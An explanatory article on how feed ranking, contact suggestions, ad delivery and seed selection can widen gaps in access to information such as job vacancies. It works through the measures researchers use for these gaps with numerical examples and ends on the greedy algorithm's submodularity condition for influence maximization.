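# How Algorithms Widen Unequal Access to Information, and How the Gaps Are Measured

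## What access to information means and how algorithms allocate it

Information access means whether a person receives a piece of information, how early, and how accurately. Much of it now depends on algorithms that order social media feeds, suggest new contacts, choose who sees an advertisement, or select whom a campaign should tell first. Each of these choices can favour some people over others. An access gap is a difference in information access between two groups, or between the individuals with the best and worst access.

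A job vacancy is a common example in this literature. *Effects of higher-order interactions and homophily on information access inequality* (Laber, Dies and colleagues, 2025) describes a posting that spreads on a social media platform through news feeds, direct messages and group chats. Friends of the first viewers hear of it next, then friends of friends, so well-connected applicants see it before people at the edge of the network do, even if nobody hides it.

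How much hearing late hurts a job seeker depends on how long the posting stays up. Davis and Samaniego de la Parra (2024), in *Application Flows*, linked 125 million applications to vacancies posted from 2012 to 2017 on Dice.com, an American job site for technical occupations. The median posting lasted seven days, and many lasted only two or three. Vacancies less than 48 hours old drew 45 percent of all applications. Comparable jobs stayed vacant, on average, more than four times as long as the postings stayed online, so someone who heard about a job in the second week would usually have found applications closed while the job was still unfilled. The data record when people applied, not when they first heard about the job, so they show how short the window was but not how much each day of delay hurt an applicant. More recently, Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search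 got worse*, reported that applications have sped up while hiring takes longer.

In *On the Fairness of Time-Critical Influence Maximization in Social Networks*, Ali, Babaei and colleagues (2019) count only the people whom information reaches before a deadline, so a person who hears a day late counts the same as one who never hears. Their example is an invented network of 38 people, with a better-connected majority of 26 and a minority of 12. The information starts with two people, chosen so that as many others as possible will hear it, and has a 70 percent chance of crossing each tie. With no deadline, it reaches an average of 48 percent of the majority and 16 percent of the minority. These averages fall to 44 and 8 percent with a deadline of four steps, and to 36 percent and zero with a deadline of two. The researchers built the network to show the effect, so the results don't show how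 common the effect is.

### Reach, timing and accuracy

Reach is the part of access that researchers model most simply. In *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks*, Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues (2019) define a person's access as the probability that the information has reached them by the time it stops spreading. Under this definition, hearing on the first day counts the same as hearing on the thirtieth. Laber and colleagues instead rank people by the order in which they hear, which can reveal a gap even when everyone eventually does.

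Neither model accounts for accuracy. In both, a person either has the information or lacks it, and every copy is as good as the original. Real job postings can be outdated or fraudulent. Davis and Samaniego de la Parra note that stale postings are common on some prominent job boards, though apparently less so on Dice.com, where employers pay for a limited number of slots. According to The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026), an impersonator and a recruiter scam followed a single genuine posting for a remote job. An applicant who hears about a job from a fake recruiter is badly informed, even one who hears early.

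An access gap is not always a problem. Fish and colleagues point out that a hiring advertisement should go to people who are eligible for the job and live in the right area, although their own model leaves this out and treats the information as equally valuable to everyone. It is harmless if electricians hear about nursing jobs less often than nurses do, but it can be a problem if some nurses hear about them less often than other equally qualified nurses. Researchers therefore have to specify which people they are comparing.

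Access also differs from creator visibility, which is how often other people see a person's posts or profile. A person can have either without the other. For example, a nurse who never posts can have excellent access to job vacancies. Laber and colleagues separate the two, with one measure for how soon a group acquires information and another for how fast information spreads when it starts in that group. Visibility still affects access indirectly. If a platform rarely shows a group's posts, and the group's members mostly follow each other, they miss some of the news they would have got from one another.

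### Networks, groups and hubs

A social network, in the mathematical sense, is a set of people (nodes) and the ties between them (edges). A tie may be a friendship, a follow or a regular exchange of messages. It can be one-way, as when someone follows an account that does not follow them back. A person's degree is the number of ties they have. Because a tie joins only two people, some researchers represent a group chat as a hyperedge, a link that can join more than two.

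Hubs are people with far more ties than most. They have more chances to hear a piece of news and more people to tell, so they tend to hear it early and to have a large influence on how far it spreads.

Homophily is the tendency of people to connect with others in their own group. Researchers measure it as the surplus of same-group ties over a baseline, the number expected if people formed ties without regard to group. In a network that is 30 percent women, for example, the baseline is that about 30 percent of everyone's contacts are women. Laber and colleagues calculate the baseline separately for each size of hyperedge, because the same people may exchange private messages with members of many groups but join group chats made up of their own. They also allow for asymmetric transmission, in which people pass information more readily to their own group than to others, even along existing ties.

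Homophily produces an access gap only when groups also differ in some other way. Ali and colleagues name size, connectivity and centrality, meaning how near a person is to the middle of the network. If two groups are the same size and equally well connected, and the same number of people in each know the news at the start, the news will spread equally well in both, even if it rarely crosses between them. When one group has an advantage, homophily keeps that advantage inside the group, and an algorithm can add to it or offset it.

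### Four points at which algorithms allocate access

The first is the ranking of a feed. A platform has far more posts for each user than they will read, so the posts it ranks far down the list are in practice unseen. Ranking systems typically optimize predicted engagement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the formula that Twitter (now X) published, in which a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions on a post, and the score is the weighted sum of these probabilities. A job vacancy that a user would be glad to know about, but would scroll past without liking or replying to, gets a low score. X released the code behind its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

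Contact suggestions ("people you may know") affect access at an earlier stage, by shaping who is connected to whom. They generally favour pairs who seem likely to connect, often people who already have friends in common. Each accepted suggestion adds a tie that can carry later information, so the effect on access is slow but lasting. Where people already know mostly their own group, suggestions drawn from friends of friends will tend to come from that group too.

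When a company pays to advertise a job, it describes the audience it wants, and the platform chooses which members of that audience see the ad. The platform uses an auction that weighs the advertiser's bid and the platform's estimate of how likely each viewer is to respond. The mix of people who see the ad can therefore differ from the mix the advertiser aimed for. This difference is called delivery skew.

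The last point is the choice of seeds, the people who receive the information first and from whom it spreads. A health agency might train a few residents of a village, or a company might give away samples. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) gave the problem its standard form, influence maximization, which is to choose a fixed number of seeds so that the expected number of people reached is as large as possible. The objective is a total, so reaching a tenth person in a well-served group counts as much as reaching the first person in a group that nobody has reached. *Time-Critical Influence Maximization in Social Networks with Time-Delayed Diffusion Process* (Chen, Lu and Zhang, 2012) adds a deadline, but its objective is still a total, the number of people reached before the deadline.

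None of the four objectives includes access gaps, so any widening the algorithms cause would be a side effect. Researchers need a standard of comparison to determine whether it occurs.

### Amplification

Amplification is an increase in exposure, or in an access gap, relative to a stated comparison. Writers often use the word without giving the comparison, and readers then learn little from it. For example, Twitter's published code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's article warns against reading this as two to four times the reach. The score feeds into a loop between the ranking system and users' reactions, so the gain in reach could be smaller or larger, and it varies with the user and the post. Measuring the gain would require a test that shows some users the feed with the boost and others the feed without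 it.

Studies usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which puts the newest post on top. The comparison is convenient because users understand chronological feeds and platforms can switch them on, but these feeds give an advantage to accounts that post often and readers who log in often. Amplification relative to a chronological feed is therefore what ranking adds to those advantages. The same ranking might look better or worse compared with a random order.

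A small example from Fish and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Information can pass from one person to a second, and from the second to a third and a fourth. Each step succeeds with a probability of 20 percent, and only the first person knows at the start. The first two people therefore have an average chance of 60 percent of being informed, and the last two have a chance of 4 percent each. An algorithm may then add one seed, meaning another person who is informed at the start. It picks the second person, because that informs the most people on average (2.4 out of four). The average chance rises to 100 percent for the first two people and 20 percent for the last two.

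Nobody is worse off than before, and the last two people are five times as likely to hear. The gap has nonetheless grown from 56 percentage points to 80, although the ratio has fallen from 15:1 to 5:1. The result looks much worse when compared with the other seed the algorithm could have picked, the third person. That choice would have informed 2.24 people on average and left a gap of only 8 points.

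### One exposure or several

The arithmetic in that example assumes that hearing something once can be enough for a person to pass it on. This kind of spread is called simple contagion, and its standard model is the independent cascade. In the model, as Kempe and colleagues describe it, the seeds start with the information. In each round, everyone who has just learned it gets one chance to inform each contact who does not yet know, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The newly informed take their turn in the next round, and the process stops when a round informs nobody new. In the general version, *p* can differ from tie to tie, but Fish and colleagues use a single value throughout.

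Distance is costly in this model. If the only route from a seed to a person runs over *d* ties, the information arrives with probability *p* multiplied by itself *d* times, which is why the third and fourth people in the example began with a chance of 4 percent. Several informed contacts help. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

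1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Complex contagion is spread in which a person usually needs exposure from several contacts before adopting something or passing it on. Its standard model is a threshold rule, which goes back to *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978). Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. He imagined 100 people in a square, one of whom will riot unprompted, one who will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of two replaces the person with a threshold of one, the crowd is almost identical, but only one person riots. Granovetter applied the same reasoning to rumours, since some people will repeat a story only after hearing it from more than one source.

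In Granovetter's square, everyone can see everyone else. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) placed the rule on a network, where people observe only their contacts and act once a certain fraction of them have acted. With a threshold of 20 percent, a person with five contacts needs one of them to act, while a hub with 50 contacts needs ten. Under simple contagion, additional contacts can only help a person hear, but under Watts's rule they also raise the number who must act before that person does.

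The term "complex contagion" comes from Centola and Macy (2007), *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*. They call a contagion complex if it takes contact with two or more sources, which they distinguish from exposures. Five reminders from one friend are five exposures but only one source. Under simple contagion, each reminder is another chance to transmit, whereas complex contagion requires contact with someone else as well. This matters for algorithms because showing a user the same person's post five times is quite different from showing them posts by five people.

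The table compares the two rules for a person with one to five informed contacts, when *p* is 20 percent and the threshold is three contacts.

| Informed contacts | Chance under simple contagion | Chance under a threshold of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 49% | 100% |
| 4 | 59% | 100% |
| 5 | 67% | 100% |

Under simple contagion, the first informed contact adds the most to a person's chance of getting the information, and each further contact adds less. Under the threshold rule, a person gets the information only once three contacts have it. Someone at the edge of a network with a single informed contact has a one in five chance under simple contagion and no chance under the threshold rule.

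Real cases are less tidy than the table. People have different thresholds, so the average over many people can be a smooth curve even if each person follows a sharp step. In some threshold models, a single contact can also be enough. Kempe and colleagues, for example, draw each person's threshold at random between zero and one, so a contact with a fifth of the total influence on someone is enough in one case out of five. Centola and Macy observe that the two kinds often produce the same S-shaped growth, so totals over time don't help much in telling them apart. That requires data on individuals and on what each of their contacts had done.

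Centola and Macy treat job information as a simple contagion, since hearing about a job once is usually enough, whereas gossip may need confirmation from an independent source. They expect complex contagion where acting requires a sacrifice or is risky, where a claim lacks credibility until others vouch for it, or where an innovation is useful only once others have adopted it. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018) gives the example of HIV, which can spread through one contact, while measures to prevent it typically need reinforcement from several. A vacancy may well involve both kinds of contagion. One message is enough to learn that a job exists, but people may need to hear from more than one person before they move to another city for it, or recommend it to a friend when fake recruiters are about.

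The best network for spreading information can also differ between the two rules. Ties between distant parts of a network speed up simple contagion, but Centola and Macy found that they can slow or stop complex contagion. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) disputes this finding for cases where people sometimes act before reaching their threshold.

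## Measures of unequal access

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure unequal access. Wang, Varol and Eliassi-Rad (2021) pointed this out in *Information Access Equality on Network Generative Models* when they chose a measure for their simulations, and researchers have proposed several more measures since. The choice matters because the same spread of information can look nearly equal on one measure and very unequal on another.

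One small example is enough to compare most measures of unequal access. News of a job vacancy is spreading through a community of 100 people, with 80 in the majority and 20 in the minority. Early on, 40 majority members and 5 minority members have heard it. Later, 76 majority members and 16 minority members have.

### Differences and ratios in reach

A group's reach is the share of its members who have heard. If I_maj is the majority's reach and I_min the minority's, then at the early point I_maj is 40/80 = 0.50 and I_min is 5/20 = 0.25. The two simplest measures are

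difference = I_maj − I_min = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25

ratio = I_min / I_maj = 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50.

Later, reach is 0.95 and 0.80, so the difference is 0.15 and the ratio 0.84.

The difference between the groups' rates can be converted directly into a number of people. At the majority's rate, ten minority members would have heard by the early point instead of five. The difference is less useful for news that few people hear. If 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another have heard, the difference is only one percentage point, although members of the first group were twice as likely to have heard. The ratio shows this, but it doesn't show how many people the gap affects.

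The ratio also depends on whether one counts the people who have heard or the people who have not. A minority member is 1.5 times as likely as a majority member not to have heard at the early point (75 percent against 50), and four times as likely at the later point (20 percent against 5). The gap therefore widens when measured by who has not heard, even though it narrows when measured by who has. For a vacancy, the share who have heard is probably the natural figure. For a warning that everyone needs, such as a drug recall, the share who have not heard may matter more.

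With more than two groups, each pair has its own difference. The survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) reports the largest of these as a standard measure. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) uses two summaries. It applies them to the likes and retweets that authors receive, but they work equally well for reach. One is the average distance between each group's mean and the mean of all the group means. The other is 1 − (lowest group mean / highest group mean), which depends only on the two extremes.

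### Reach over time

Wang and colleagues follow the gap through the whole spread with a relative measure:

relative gap = (I_maj − I_min) / (I_maj + I_min).

In the example, the relative gap is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 at the early point and 0.15/1.75 = 0.09 at the later one. It lies between −1 and 1, where zero means equal reach and a positive value means that the majority is ahead. The relative gap contains the same information as the ratio, but it treats the two groups symmetrically and stays defined when one of them has no informed members. It can be extreme at the start. If the only informed person is in the majority, the relative gap reaches its maximum of 1, even though the other 79 majority members are no better off than the minority.

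Wang and colleagues also divide time by the total duration of the spread, so that they can compare fast and slow networks at the same stage. The halfway stage might come after a day in one network and after a month in another. This scaling is reasonable for studying how a gap develops, but a job vacancy closes on a calendar date, when the two networks may be at very different stages.

Acquisition fairness comes from a study of whether women in physics learn of new work as early as men do. Zappalà, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Gender disparities in the dissemination and acquisition of scientific knowledge*, divide the minority's share of the informed by its share of the population:

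acquisition fairness = (5/45) / (20/100) = 0.56.

Laber and colleagues write this measure as the minority's reach divided by everyone's reach, which gives the same number, 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. A value below 1 means the minority is behind. At the later point, the value is 0.80/0.92 = 0.87. Both teams average the measure over many simulated runs, but this example uses only one.

Acquisition fairness depends on the groups' relative sizes as well as their reach. If each group made up half the community, with reach still at 0.25 for the minority and 0.50 for the majority, overall reach would be 0.375 and acquisition fairness would be 0.67 instead of 0.56. Comparing acquisition fairness between populations with different shares of minority members can therefore be misleading.

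The measure also moves towards 1 as the information spreads, partly because of arithmetic. Once 92 people have heard, they must include at least 12 of the 20 minority members, because the majority has only 80. Acquisition fairness therefore cannot be lower than 0.60/0.92 = 0.65, however badly the network serves the minority.

| Measure | Early point | Later point | Value if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
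| Difference in reach | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Ratio of reach, minority to majority | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Ratio of the shares not reached, minority to majority | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Relative gap | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Acquisition fairness | 0.56 | 0.87 | 1 |

The relevant column depends on when the information expires. In hiring, American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The rule was not designed for information access, but it provides a convenient threshold. With the same network and algorithm, the ratio is 0.50 if the vacancy closes at the early point, far below the threshold, and 0.84 if it closes at the later point, above the threshold.

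The choice of when to measure can also change which of two algorithms is more equal. Suppose a second algorithm informs 32 majority and 7 minority members by the early point, and 72 and 13 by the later one. Its relative gap rises from 0.07 to 0.16, while the original algorithm's falls from 0.33 to 0.09. The second algorithm therefore gives more equal access to a vacancy that closes quickly, but the original does so for one that stays open.

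Studies differ in when they measure access as information spreads. Ali and colleagues set a deadline in advance. Zappalà and colleagues stop the spread once it has reached a chosen share of the population, from 1 to 50 percent. They find that women are most underrepresented among the earliest people to hear. Laber and colleagues plot acquisition fairness against the share of people informed, so they don't have to choose a single moment.

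Averaging over moments is riskier, because positive and negative values can cancel out. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021) met this problem when measuring creator visibility in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*. They compared the minority's share of the top 5 percent of a ranking, the top 10 percent and so on with its share of the network, and averaged the differences. An average near zero could mean that the minority was overrepresented at some cut-offs and underrepresented at others. They suggest that such a ranking could still count as fair because the bias ran both ways. That argument is weaker for people receiving information, because a group's lead during one half of the spread does not make up for being behind when the vacancy closes.

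### The order in which people hear

To compare the order in which two groups receive information, Laber and colleagues calculate the Wasserstein distance between the groups' ranks. This is the smallest average number of places that one group's ranks would have to move to match the other's, with an adjustment for the groups' different sizes.

Suppose six people hear a piece of information one after another. The four in the majority have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the two in the minority have ranks 4 and 6. Because the majority is twice as large, each minority rank is matched with two majority ranks. Matching ranks 1 and 2 with 4 means moving them three and two places, and matching ranks 3 and 5 with 6 means moving them three places and one. The average move is 9/4 = 2.25 places.

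The same number comes from adding up the difference in reach each time a new person hears.

| People informed | Latest to hear | Majority reach | Minority reach | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Majority | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Majority | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Minority | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Majority | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | Minority | 1 | 1 | 0 |
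| Total | | | | 2.25 |

The largest possible value is half the number of people, here 3, which occurs when everyone in one group hears before anyone in the other. The measure can be computed from a single run.

The distance does not show which group is ahead. If the order were reversed, so that the minority had ranks 1 and 3, the distance would still be 2.25. It can also be positive when neither group is ahead on average. If the majority has ranks 1, 2, 5 and 6 and the minority has ranks 3 and 4, both groups have an average rank of 3.5, but the distance is 1.5. A reader needs the average ranks, or acquisition fairness, to tell which group, if either, is at a disadvantage.

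Ranks also leave out how much time passes between one person hearing and the next. The distance is 2.25 whether the six people hear within an hour or over a year. The distance also has no deadline, so a difference in reach late in the spread counts as much as an early one.

In small groups, chance alone produces large distances. There are 15 ways to place two minority members among six ranks. If all are equally likely, the average distance is about 1.77, and four of the 15 give 2.25 or more. The example is therefore weak evidence that anything favours the majority. Chance has less effect in a network of thousands, but a study of a school class or a small village should compare its result with the distances produced by shuffling the group labels.

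### Receiving and spreading

The measures so far concern what a group receives. Zappalà and colleagues also measure how well information spreads when it starts in a group, which they call diffusion fairness. They choose a target share of the population and compare how long the information takes to reach it:

diffusion fairness = average time when a majority member starts / average time when a minority member starts.

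If news that starts with a majority member takes 10 days to reach half the community, and news that starts with a minority member takes 12.5 days, diffusion fairness is 0.80. A value below 1 means that information from minority members travels more slowly. The measure doesn't account for who receives the information, so in the community of 100, the first 50 people to hear could all be majority members.

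Diffusion fairness matters for access when information starts inside the group, for example when minority employers advertise first to people they know.

Jalali, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness of Information Flow in Social Networks*, combine receiving and spreading in a metric called Information Unfairness. It describes a network without reference to any particular seeds. For every pair of people, they calculate how much information starting with one would reach the other within *k* steps. They limit the number of steps because most important information expires. They then average these flows within each group and between groups. In the version they use, Information Unfairness is the highest of the averages minus the lowest:

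Information Unfairness = highest average flow − lowest average flow.

There are two ways to calculate the flow between two people. A simulation gives the probability that the information arrives. A quicker method adds up the probabilities of the routes of up to *k* steps, leaving out routes that go straight back to the person they just came from. The sum is the expected number of times the information arrives, which can exceed one.

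Jalali and colleagues illustrate the metric with three networks, each of 20 people (half red, half blue) and 19 ties. Information has a 50 percent chance of crossing each tie, and *k* is four. The table gives the average flows, calculated with the quicker method.

| Network | Red to red | Blue to blue | Between red and blue | Information Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red members isolated from each other | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
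| Well mixed | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Groups segregated | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The isolated and segregated networks have similar scores but need different remedies. Jalali and colleagues suggest adding ties among red members in the isolated network and between the groups in the segregated one. The standard coefficient of homophily would not reliably distinguish such cases. In three other networks that Jalali and colleagues present, the coefficient is 0.67 each time, while Information Unfairness is 0.64, 0.15 and 0.57.

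Despite their similar scores, the two networks also differ in how much information each group receives. If the information is equally likely to start with any other person, a blue member of the isolated network receives nearly twice as much as a red one, about 0.15 against 0.08. In the segregated network the figures are 0.14 and 0.12, so segregation does little harm to either group's total. It becomes a serious problem if the valuable information starts mainly on one side, because a red member receives only 0.08 from a blue source while a blue member receives 0.20. Information Unfairness measures this vulnerability, not whether it has caused any harm.

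Dense networks carry more information, which enlarges the differences between averages. To compare networks, Jalali and colleagues divide each flow by the flow expected in a random network with the same density. They can also use random networks in which each person keeps their original number of ties, to see how much of the unfairness comes from one group having more contacts. They add that this difference in contacts would not necessarily excuse the unfairness.

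Complex contagion is a problem for measures that start the information with one person, as Zappalà and colleagues and Jalali and colleagues do. If everyone needs to hear from at least two contacts, a single person cannot inform anybody. Diffusion fairness then has no spreading times to compare, and the simulated version of Information Unfairness would be zero, the same score as a perfectly fair network. These measures need several starting points under complex contagion, and the result will depend on how close together they are.

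### Gaps inside groups

A group's reach is an average, so different situations can produce the same figure. Suppose many vacancies pass through the community of 100, and the minority's reach at the early point is always about 0.25. In one version, each of its 20 members has a 25 percent chance of hearing about each vacancy. In another, the same five members always hear and the other 15 never do. The difference, ratio, relative gap and acquisition fairness are the same on average, but in the second version three-quarters of the minority has no access.

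Fish and colleagues measure access by the person with the lowest probability of hearing. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the *n* people in the network, then

maximin access = the smallest of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ.

Maximin access is named for the aim of maximizing the minimum. It has been compared with John Rawls's difference principle, under which inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. Among the minority members, maximin access is 0.25 in the first version and zero in the second.

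Other researchers use the same word for groups. *On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization* (2023) distinguishes Fish and colleagues' individual version from the group version, which measures the reach of the worst-off group. According to *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (2025), the group version is widely used. In the example, it is 0.25 at the early point and 0.80 at the later one. Like any other group average, it doesn't show differences within a group.

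The individual version has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on the person with the least access. If someone has no ties and is not a seed, maximin access is zero, even if everyone else's chances double. It is also hard to estimate. If a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving the information, an estimate from 1,000 simulated runs will be zero about 37 percent of the time.

Fish and colleagues place the minimum and the ordinary average in one family, the generalized means:

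((*p*₁^φ + *p*₂^φ + … + *p*ₙ^φ) / *n*)^(1/φ).

When φ is 1, the measure is the average probability, or overall reach. Lowering φ gives more weight to low probabilities, and as φ approaches −∞, only the lowest counts. For two people with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.50 when φ is 1, 0.30 as φ approaches 0, 0.18 when φ is −1, and 0.10 as φ approaches −∞. A φ between the extremes gives priority to people with low probabilities without making the result depend only on the lowest one.

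### Concentration

Concentration measures, which come from research on income, show how unevenly something is distributed among individuals without requiring information about groups. Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, recommend them to platforms partly because companies often lack demographic data or choose not to collect it. Platforms have mostly applied the measures to creator visibility, but they work for any non-negative quantity, including how much people receive.

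The best known is the Gini index. If *x*ᵢ is the amount that person *i* receives, then

Gini = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2*n* × sum of all *x*ᵢ).

Zero means everyone receives the same amount. If one person receives everything, the value is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is close to 1 in a large population. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for the exposure of recommended items, and a version that gives more weight to places near the top of the list.

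The Gini index is of little use for a single piece of information that people either have or lack, because it always equals the share of people who lack it. In the example, the index is 0.55 at the early point and 0.08 at the later one. The early value would still be 0.55 if all 45 informed people belonged to the majority. Concentration measures become informative when the quantity has degrees, such as the number of vacancies a person hears about in a year.

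Even then, a Gini index and a group gap can change independently. Ghosh and colleagues show this with six people, three in each of two groups, who share 200 units. An allocation that fits their figures is 10, 20 and 30 for the first group and 40, 50 and 50 for the second. The Gini index is 0.25, and the groups' averages are 20 and about 47. If the person with 10 and a person with 50 swap amounts, the Gini index stays at 0.25, but both groups average about 33. If the original amounts instead become more equal within each group, at 20, 20 and 20 in the first and 45, 50 and 45 in the second, the Gini index falls to 0.21 while the gap between the groups' averages stays the same.

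Ghosh and colleagues then checked whether this independence occurs in practice, and found that concentration and group gaps in engagement on Twitter tended to rise and fall together. This supports using concentration as a warning sign where group data are missing, although the two measures are not interchangeable and the study's data cover authors rather than readers.

The top share is easier to explain to a general audience. It is the part of the total that goes to the best-placed people, for instance

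top 1 percent share = amount received by the top 1 percent / total amount received.

In the original six-person allocation, the top third receives 100 of the 200 units, or 50 percent. The top share stays the same however the remaining people divide the other units, so it cannot show whether those at the bottom have a little or nothing.

The Atkinson index corrects this with a parameter ε that sets how much weight the low end receives. It equals

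1 − (generalized mean with φ = 1 − ε) / (ordinary mean).

For the six people, the index is 0.13 when ε is 1 and 0.28 when ε is 2. As ε grows, the index approaches 1 minus the lowest amount divided by the mean, here 0.70, so at that extreme it is similar to maximin access. Lazovich and colleagues give the limit as 1, which is correct only if somebody receives nothing. When ε is 1 or more, the index equals 1 if even one person receives nothing, which is a problem for access data in which many people never hear the information. LinkedIn has used the index in experiments on its own platform, part of a wider programme that *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) describes.

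All three measures are relative, so none of them changes if an algorithm halves the number of vacancies each person hears about. They therefore need to be reported with the average amount of information people receive.

### Choosing the groups

The gap a comparison finds depends on how people are grouped, and some groupings can hide it. Suppose that young men and older women have a reach of 0.80, and young women and older men 0.20, with all four groups the same size. Men and women then both have a reach of 0.50, as do young and older people, so the gap appears only when people are grouped by both age and sex.

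Missing labels also make gaps harder to measure. Zappalà and colleagues inferred gender from names and calculated their fairness measures only from scientists whose gender they could infer, although the others could still pass on information in the model. Laber and colleagues kept scientists with ambiguous names and assigned them a gender at random, according to the estimated probabilities. They found less inequality in physics than the earlier study and attributed the difference to this choice. Random labelling errors mix the two groups, which tends to shrink the measured gap.

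Fish and colleagues avoid demographic labels by allowing any division of the population into two parts, as long as the parts together cover everyone. Without this requirement, a gap between two well-served groups could count as harm, even if it arose while an algorithm was bringing a badly served third group up to their level.

### Choosing the target

Every measure also assumes a target. The most common is equal reach. Acquisition fairness has the same target, because the minority's share of the informed matches its share of the population exactly when the two groups' reach is equal. Proportional seeding, which matches each group's share of the seeds to its share of the population, is a different target. A campaign with ten seeds could meet it by choosing eight majority and two minority members and still produce the unequal result in the example. Chowdhary, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024),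 in *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport*, call proportional seeding "equality" and equal expected reach "equity".

*Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* (Tsang, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) proposes a target under which information should reach at least as many members of each group as it would if the group left the network with its proportional share of the seeds. If two minority seeds would inform five minority members on their own, the early point of the example meets the target, despite a ratio of 0.50. The target protects a group from losing out by being part of the larger network, but it allows any gap that comes from the group's own lack of ties, which may be the disadvantage that a campaign wants to correct.

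When only some people need the information, reach should be measured among them. Suppose the vacancy is for a nurse, and the community has 20 majority nurses and 10 minority nurses. If 10 of the majority members who have heard at the early point are nurses, and all five of the minority members who have heard are nurses, reach among nurses is 0.50 in both groups and the gap disappears. With other numbers, the gap could grow. Reliable data on need are rarer than data on group membership, and an algorithm's estimate of who is interested is a poor substitute because it may reflect who received such information in the past.

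Equal averages can also conceal very unequal outcomes. Chowdhary and colleagues give the case of two groups that each have a 50 percent chance of hearing. If both hear or neither does, every outcome is equal. If the two chances are independent, then half the time one whole group hears and the other does not. Expected reach is 0.50 for both groups either way. They therefore calculate the gap in each run before averaging:

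mutual fairness = average of (1 − |I_maj − I_min|).

This gives 1 for the linked groups and 0.50 for the independent ones. Whether the difference matters depends on how often the situation recurs. The luck may even out over hundreds of vacancies, but a group that misses out in a single vaccination campaign doesn't get another chance.

Mutual fairness is also 1 when nobody hears anything, and the difference in reach likewise counts this case as perfectly fair. Chowdhary and colleagues propose a version that also rewards total reach, with a weight the user sets. When fairness and reach have equal weight, their formula simplifies to the reach of the worse-off group in each run, averaged over all runs. In the example, this is 0.25 at the early point, 0.80 at the later one, and zero if the news never spreads.

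### Adding accuracy

None of these measures accounts for whether the information is correct. The simplest fix is to count only people with an accurate version. Suppose 36 of the 40 informed majority members have the right closing date for the vacancy at the early point, but only 3 of the 5 informed minority members do. Accurate reach is then 36/80 = 0.45 for the majority and 3/20 = 0.15 for the minority. The ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.33, the relative gap rises from 0.33 to 0.50, and acquisition fairness falls from 0.56 to 0.38.

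Accurate reach is ordinary reach multiplied by accuracy, the share of informed people whose version is right, so it helps to report the two separately. The minority has half the majority's reach and two-thirds of its accuracy (0.60 against 0.90), so its accurate reach is one-third of the majority's. An algorithm that favours the majority's posts could explain the difference in reach. The difference in accuracy might have another cause, such as a longer chain of people repeating the date from memory.

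When accuracy is a matter of degree, each person's version can have a score from 0 to 1, and the average score replaces the share of people informed. The order measure ranks people by when they first have a correct version, so someone who hears the wrong date on Monday and a correction on Thursday is ranked as of Thursday.

False information can be worse than none, as when a fake recruiter obtains an applicant's bank details. Such cases could be scored below zero. The difference in average scores would still be meaningful, but the Gini and Atkinson indices would not, because they require non-negative values.

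## Mathematical results on choosing whom to inform first

Influence maximization is difficult because there are so many possible sets of seeds. In a network of 1,000 people, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists. Even calculating the exact reach of one set can take too long, so researchers usually estimate it from simulations. Kempe and colleagues showed in 2003 that a simple method, the greedy algorithm, always comes within a known distance of the best total. This guarantee covers only the total, so the algorithm can still leave out a whole group.

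### The greedy algorithm

The algorithm chooses one seed at a time:

1. Start with no seeds.
2. For each person who is not yet a seed, estimate how many more people the information would reach if that person became one.
3. Make the person with the largest gain a seed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *k* seeds.

The resulting seeds achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the largest possible expected reach. This guarantee depends on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. Let *f* be the expected reach, let *A* be a set of seeds, and let *B* contain everyone in *A* and perhaps others. For any person *x* outside *B*,

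*f*(*A* plus *x*) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* plus *x*) − *f*(*B*).

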